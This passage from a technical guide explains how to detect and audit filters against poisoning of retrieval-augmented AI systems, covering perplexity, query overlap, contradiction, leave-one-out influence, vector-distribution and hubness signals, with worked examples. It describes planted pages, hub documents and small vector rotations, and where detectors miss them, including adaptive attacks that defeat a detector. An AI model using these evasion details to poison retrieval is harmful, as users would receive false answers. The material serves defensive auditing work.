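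Researchers usually summarise a screening tool by its AUC, also called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack record scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three attack records score 9, 6 and 2, and three clean records score 5, 3 and 1. The attack record scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. An AUC of 1.00 means every attack record scores above every clean one, and 0.50 is no better than chance. Below 0.50, clean records tend to score higher than attack records. AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the operator will get at the threshold they choose.

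| Signal | What it measures | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording | How improbable the words are according to a language model | Text that software optimised token by token | Fluent planted text, altered vectors |
| Query overlap | Share of the question's words that appear in the passage | Planted text that repeats the question | Planted text in different words, altered vectors |
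| Near-duplicates | Passages with almost the same text or vector | Batches written from one template, copies with one changed fact | Full paraphrases |
| Contradiction | Whether two passages can both be true | False claims about facts already in the corpus | False claims on new subjects |
| Influence on the answer | Change in the answer when a passage is removed | One passage that determines the answer | Several passages with the same false claim |
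| Vector length and distribution | Distance from typical clean vectors | Large changes to vectors, some configuration errors | Small changes |
| Hubness | Number of queries that retrieve the chunk | Text or vectors designed to appear for many questions | A document aimed at one question |

### Unusual wording

The standard measure of unusual wording is perplexity. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

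perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. If the last probability is 0.0001 instead, the perplexity rises to 20.

Passages optimised token by token are the obvious target for a perplexity filter. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, describe their optimised passages as valid but non-fluent, though they didn't test a perplexity filter on them. A page that begins with an employee's question and continues with a false allowance should have normal perplexity, because it consists of ordinary sentences. So should the fluent, misleading pages that language models write.

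Averaging perplexity over a long chunk can also hide a short stretch of odd text. If 285 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 10 and 15 optimised tokens have one of 10,000, the whole chunk scores only 14. A 30-token window containing all 15 optimised tokens scores about 316. The auditor should therefore check whether the filter scores short windows as well as whole chunks. Parts lists, program code and tables can score high without any attack, so each document type may need its own threshold.

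### Query overlap and diversity

An overlap filter rejects passages that contain too many of the question's words. Sung and colleagues gave rare words more weight and calculated:

coverage = (total weight of the question's words found in the passage) / (total weight of the question's words)

Suppose "spend", "food", "work" and "trip" have weights 2, 3, 1 and 2. A planted page that repeats the question has a coverage of 8/8, or 1. A genuine page about booking a work trip has 3/8, or 0.375, and the policy on meals during business travel has 0.

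The table shows results for their hybrid retriever. Without the filter, its nDCG@10 on the clean index was 0.465 for SciFact and 0.267 for NFCorpus.

| Collection | Reject at a coverage of | Exposure, full question planted | Exposure, four words planted | nDCG@10, clean index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.95 | 0% | 78.0% | 0.440 |
| SciFact | 0.40 | Not reported | 5.3% | 0.082 |
| NFCorpus | 0.95 | 0% | 22.3% | 0.134 |
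| NFCorpus | 0.40 | Not reported | 0.3% | 0.065 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the filter stopped every document that repeated the whole question, as Sung and colleagues expected, because the rule matches the attack so closely. It reduced the quality of clean results only slightly on SciFact but halved it on NFCorpus, where 3.4% to 4.0% of queries also returned fewer than ten results. This is probably because NFCorpus queries average only about 2.5 usable words, so a relevant document often contains them all. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 stopped most documents containing four of the question's words, but it ruined ordinary search on both collections.

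A company's own FAQ page that repeats an employee's question would also have a coverage of 1, so the filter would remove the short, direct answers that may help a company compete with planted text. An operator could apply the rule only to text from outside sources, which would protect the FAQ but miss planted text from a trusted source.

Reordering results for variety doesn't solve the problem either. Sung and colleagues tested maximal marginal relevance, which selects the most relevant result first and then penalises later candidates for resembling those already selected. Target exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus. Because the penalty applies only after the first selection, a planted document that ranks first keeps its place. Ranking quality on SciFact rose from an nDCG of 0.183 to 0.234, probably because some repeated planted documents moved down.

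### Near-duplicates and contradictions

A near-duplicate check can find planted documents written from the same template. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes Cisco's open-source scanner, which groups records with identical text hashes and looks for vectors that are very close together. The scanner gives less weight to large groups, which are often standard company text. The published experiments don't measure this part of the scanner separately.

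Changed facts are also easiest to spot in near-duplicates. If the corpus says "Employees may claim 45 euros a day for meals during business travel" and a new chunk repeats the sentence with 90 euros, a reviewer who sees the two side by side will notice the different figure. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried a signal for such edits in an exploratory test and got an AUC of 0.998, but the signal fails when the text is fully paraphrased.

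Screening for contradictions failed badly in their test, though it seems a more direct solution. The test used a small natural language inference model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The AUC was 0.18 for updates that silently changed a fact. The model classified a near-copy with a changed fact as agreeing with the original, apparently because most of the words matched.

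Reversing the scores would turn 0.18 into 0.82, but the operator would then be flagging text for agreeing with the corpus, including innocent copies and corrected typing errors. An operator looking for suspicious near-copies would do better to search for them directly and compare the names, dates and amounts.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also used the model to screen new chunks, quarantining any that it estimated had at least a 0.5 probability of contradicting the nearest existing sentences. This screening quarantined a harmless addition and mishandled a poisoned one that didn't overlap with anything in the corpus. Even a correctly detected contradiction doesn't show which text is false, since a genuine rise in the meal allowance contradicts last year's policy. They conclude that requiring editors to approve changes to existing text is more reliable.

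### Removing a passage that changes the answer

A filter can also test a passage by its effect on the language model. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, published in July, answer each question once with all the retrieved passages and once with each passage left out. They score passage i as:

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔHᵢ is the fall in the model's uncertainty when the passage is removed. If the similarity is 0.40 and uncertainty falls by 0.20, the score is 0.60 + 0.10, or 0.70. The filter discards the highest-scoring passage. With five passages, the filter needs six calls to the language model instead of one, and the service must return token probabilities as well as text.

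The test used Natural Questions, and language models rewrote genuine passages to make them false. At 10% poisoning, 10.1% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary retriever and 7.2% against one trained to rank such rewrites lower. The filter reduced both rates to zero and also stopped every attack at 30% poisoning.

The zero success rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because Kumar and colleagues ran each condition only once, with just 33 to 190 questions open to attack. For example, the two undefended rates would match seven and five successes among 69 questions, and zero successes in 69 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 4.2%. The filter also lowered the share of questions with the gold document in the top five, from 31.8% to 27.4% at 30% poisoning with the specially trained retriever.

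Kumar and colleagues exclude six kinds of attack from their claims: manipulation of opinions, instructions hidden in documents, floods of irrelevant passages, backdoor triggers, malicious queries and gradient-optimised attacks. They also haven't yet tested the filter on the texts from *PoisonedRAG*. Auditors of a system with this defence would therefore need to run their own tests for most of the attacks in earlier sections.

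Two planted pages with the same false figure can hide each other's effect, as they can when an auditor removes passages by hand. The filter can also miss small changes to the answer. The answers "45 euros a day" and "90 euros a day" may have very similar embeddings, which would make 1 − sᵢ small even though the planted page changed the answer. The filter may also discard a genuine passage that the employee needs, because removing the only genuine passage that contains the allowance changes the answer too.

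### Vector length and distribution

Screening vectors is most useful when the operator can't re-embed the corpus, since re-embedding would check each vector against its own text. The simplest screen is to measure each vector's length. If the pipeline scales every vector to length 1, a different length suggests a wrong setting, a damaged record or a vector from elsewhere. This check misses vectors that have the right length but point in the wrong direction.

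Distribution detectors learn what clean vectors look like and flag those that don't fit. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger tested two standard ones. Isolation Forest divides the data at random and gives a high score to vectors that separate from the rest after few divisions. One-Class SVM learns a boundary around the clean vectors. Wanger trained both on 27 clean vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, then tested them on 41 others and on altered copies of those 41. The angles below are converted from the average cosine.

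| Change | Angle from the original | AUC, Isolation Forest | AUC, One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | Under 2° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak noise | 15° | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Medium noise | 29° | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Same shift added to every vector | 58° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strong noise | 70° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both detectors were perfect on the largest changes and no better than chance on small rotations. Weak noise, the more informative case for auditing retrieval, moved vectors by about 15 degrees, and neither detector reliably separated them from unchanged vectors. The median angular margin in the recomputation tests was 5.2 to 7.4 degrees, so an attacker could reorder many results with a much smaller change. These numbers come from different models and random changes, so they don't predict the detection rate for a targeted 6-degree turn, but they give no reason to expect a high one.

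Wanger traced conflicting results for larger rotations to the difference between artificial and real data. On randomly generated vectors, neither detector exceeded an AUC of 0.53 at any of 35 settings, even when the rotation moved vectors by 47 degrees. On real embeddings, One-Class SVM reached 0.92 at about 33 degrees. A further test with 6,705 training vectors from another model gave 0.83 at about 26 degrees. Real embeddings cluster in part of the available space, so a large rotation can move them out of that part, but the random vectors had no such clustering. An auditor should therefore test a detector on altered copies of the company's own vectors.

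A single noise setting doesn't allow a fair comparison between models. The default noise gave an AUC of 0.92 for one open model and 0.50 for another, nomic-embed-text. For nomic-embed-text, the average cosine between the original and noised vectors was 1.000, so the noise had hardly moved them and there was little to detect. The report should give the angle of each change as well as the software setting.

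### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

At medium noise, Isolation Forest detected 65.9% of altered vectors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose an index holds a million vectors, of which 50 are altered. At those rates:

- altered vectors found: 50 × 0.659 = 33
- false alarms: 999,950 × 0.05 = about 50,000

A reviewer would find one altered vector for roughly every 1,500 alarms and would miss 17 altered vectors. At the stricter setting, with a false alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate in the test fell to 39.0%. The reviewer would then find about 20 altered vectors among 10,000 alarms, which is a better ratio but still too many alarms to check by hand in practice.

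The rates are uncertain because the test had only 41 vectors of each kind. The detection rate of 65.9% is 27 out of 41, with a 95% interval of 51% to 78%. One-Class SVM had a perfect score at this noise level, but finding no false alarms among 41 clean vectors is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 7%, or 70,000 per million clean vectors.

The same detector is much more useful after other evidence has narrowed the search. If all 50 altered vectors are among 1,000 that a compromised service account wrote, it would find the same 33 with about 48 false alarms. But recomputing all 1,000 vectors would be easy and more reliable. For a large index, screening is useful for deciding which records to recompute first.

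### Hubness

A hub is a chunk that appears in the results for unusually many queries. With Q as a set of test queries and T(q) as the top-k for query q, the hubness count and the hub rate of a chunk d are:

N(d) = number of queries q in Q for which d is in T(q)

h(d) = N(d) / |Q|

Suppose k is 2 and the auditor asks five unrelated questions:

| Question about | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
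| Meals | Meal policy | Chunk X |
| Parking | Chunk X | Parking rules |
| Printers | Printer guide | Chunk X |
| Holidays | Holiday calendar | Leave policy |
| Visas | Visa form | Chunk X |

Chunk X has a count of 4 and a hub rate of 80%, while every other chunk in the table has a count of 1. The average count over all chunks in the index is k × |Q| divided by the number of chunks, so a larger index needs more queries for the counts to be informative.

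This signal works for both planted text and altered vectors because it depends only on what the system retrieves. It suits attacks designed to affect results for many questions, but a false page about the meal allowance may have a count of 1 and look normal.

The scanner by Habler and colleagues compares each chunk's hub rate with the median and measures how widely the queries that retrieve it are spread across topics. On two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. On a small finance collection, the top five were exactly the five planted hubs. The researchers created the hubs as vectors without finding text that would produce them, so the results apply more directly to someone who can write to the index than to an outsider.

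The researchers ran the scanner on a million MS MARCO passages with no attack present. No passage scored 10 or more, whereas the planted hubs in the other tests scored 13 to 17, and the researchers suggest investigating anything above 10. The planted hubs came from much smaller collections, however, so an operator should plant a few test hubs in a copy of the real index before adopting that threshold.

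Their test of hubs aimed at one topic shows that AUC can be misleading. They added ten of these targeted hubs and 15 harmless ones that appeared for questions on all topics. The AUC for the targeted hubs was 0.995, but the harmless hubs filled the short review list, so the scan found none of the targeted ones. When the scan used only questions on the targeted topic, it found all ten.

Pathak and Sharma instead check each document before it becomes searchable, which prevents the damage a hub could do between two scans. They keep a fixed set of test queries and record the similarity score a new document would need to enter each query's top ten. They quarantine the document if it would enter too many of these top-ten lists. In an index of 100,000 documents with 5,571 test queries, the limit was about four queries. The check added about 3% to ingestion time.

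At the main setting, the check caught all the hubs made directly as vectors. For hubs made from real text, it caught 91% on average over five runs, with a range of 79% to 100%. The false alarms depended heavily on the kind of document:

| Genuine documents | Number tested | Quarantined |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1,500 | 1.1% |
| Wikipedia passages on other subjects | 1,500 | 0% |
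| The 1% most often retrieved | 1,000 | 86.2% |

About 86% of the most frequently retrieved 1% of documents are falsely flagged, which probably accounts for most of the overall false-alarm rate of about 1%. This is a serious problem because these may be the documents that users need most. The score can't distinguish them from planted hubs, so a reviewer has to check where they came from.

In contrast to the scanner test, Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from separate checks for each topic. In most of the models they used, the embeddings of questions on different topics had broadly similar directions, so a hub that dominated one topic also appeared for others. The exception was a distinct, tightly focused medical collection with only 50 queries, where both the overall and per-topic checks could miss a hub. In the other study, harmless hubs could also take up some of the fixed number of places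 on the review list, which a score threshold avoids. An auditor can run an overall scan and then repeat it for the most sensitive topics, with enough questions on each.

### Auditing a filter

A filter's published results apply to the documents and attacks in that study. To find out what it does in a particular system, the auditor can use this procedure:

1. Divide the genuine documents, queries and planted documents into a tuning set and a test set. Keep everything written from one template in the same set, because near-copies in both would make the filter look better than it is.
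2. Choose the threshold on the tuning set, for example to allow 1% false alarms, and don't change it after looking at the test results.
3. Include attacks the filter wasn't built for. A test of an overlap filter needs planted pages that paraphrase the question, and a test of a hubness filter needs pages aimed at one question. If the filter is supposed to protect vectors, add vectors turned by several known angles.
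4. Report detection separately for each kind of attack, and false alarms separately for each kind of genuine document.
5. Run the same queries on the clean index with the filter on and off. Compare nDCG and the share of queries with a gold document in the top-k, and count the queries that now receive fewer than k chunks.
6. Repeat the comparison with the planted documents added, to measure how much the filter reduces exposure.

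The fifth step matters because losing a few documents can affect many queries. Suppose a filter quarantines only 100 of 10,000 chunks, but those 100 include the gold documents for 24 of 300 test queries. If 255 queries (85%) had a gold document in the top five before filtering, only 231 (77%) may have one afterwards. The operator has to weigh that loss against the reduction in exposure on the same queries.

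The auditor should also check the documents assumed to be clean in the tuning set. If someone has already planted pages or altered vectors among them, the filter may learn to treat such tampering as normal. To tune a vector detector, the auditor should use embeddings freshly computed from checked source documents.

Filters that are used together need to be tested as a group. If five independent filters each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 4.9% of genuine documents will trigger at least one of them. The filters may also miss the same attacks, so the auditor can't multiply their individual miss rates to estimate how often an attack gets past all of them.

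Attackers who know how a detector works can often adapt to it. *VectorSmuggle* tested a One-Class SVM detector against random changes to vectors and against changes of the same maximum size made by an attacker with full access to the detector. The AUC was 1.00 for the random changes and 0.00 for the attacker's changes, which made every altered vector score as more normal than the clean ones. Habler and colleagues have not yet tested their scanner against adaptive attackers. Unless a specialist team has tested the filter against such attackers, the audit report should state that the measured detection rate applies only to attackers who don't adapt to it.
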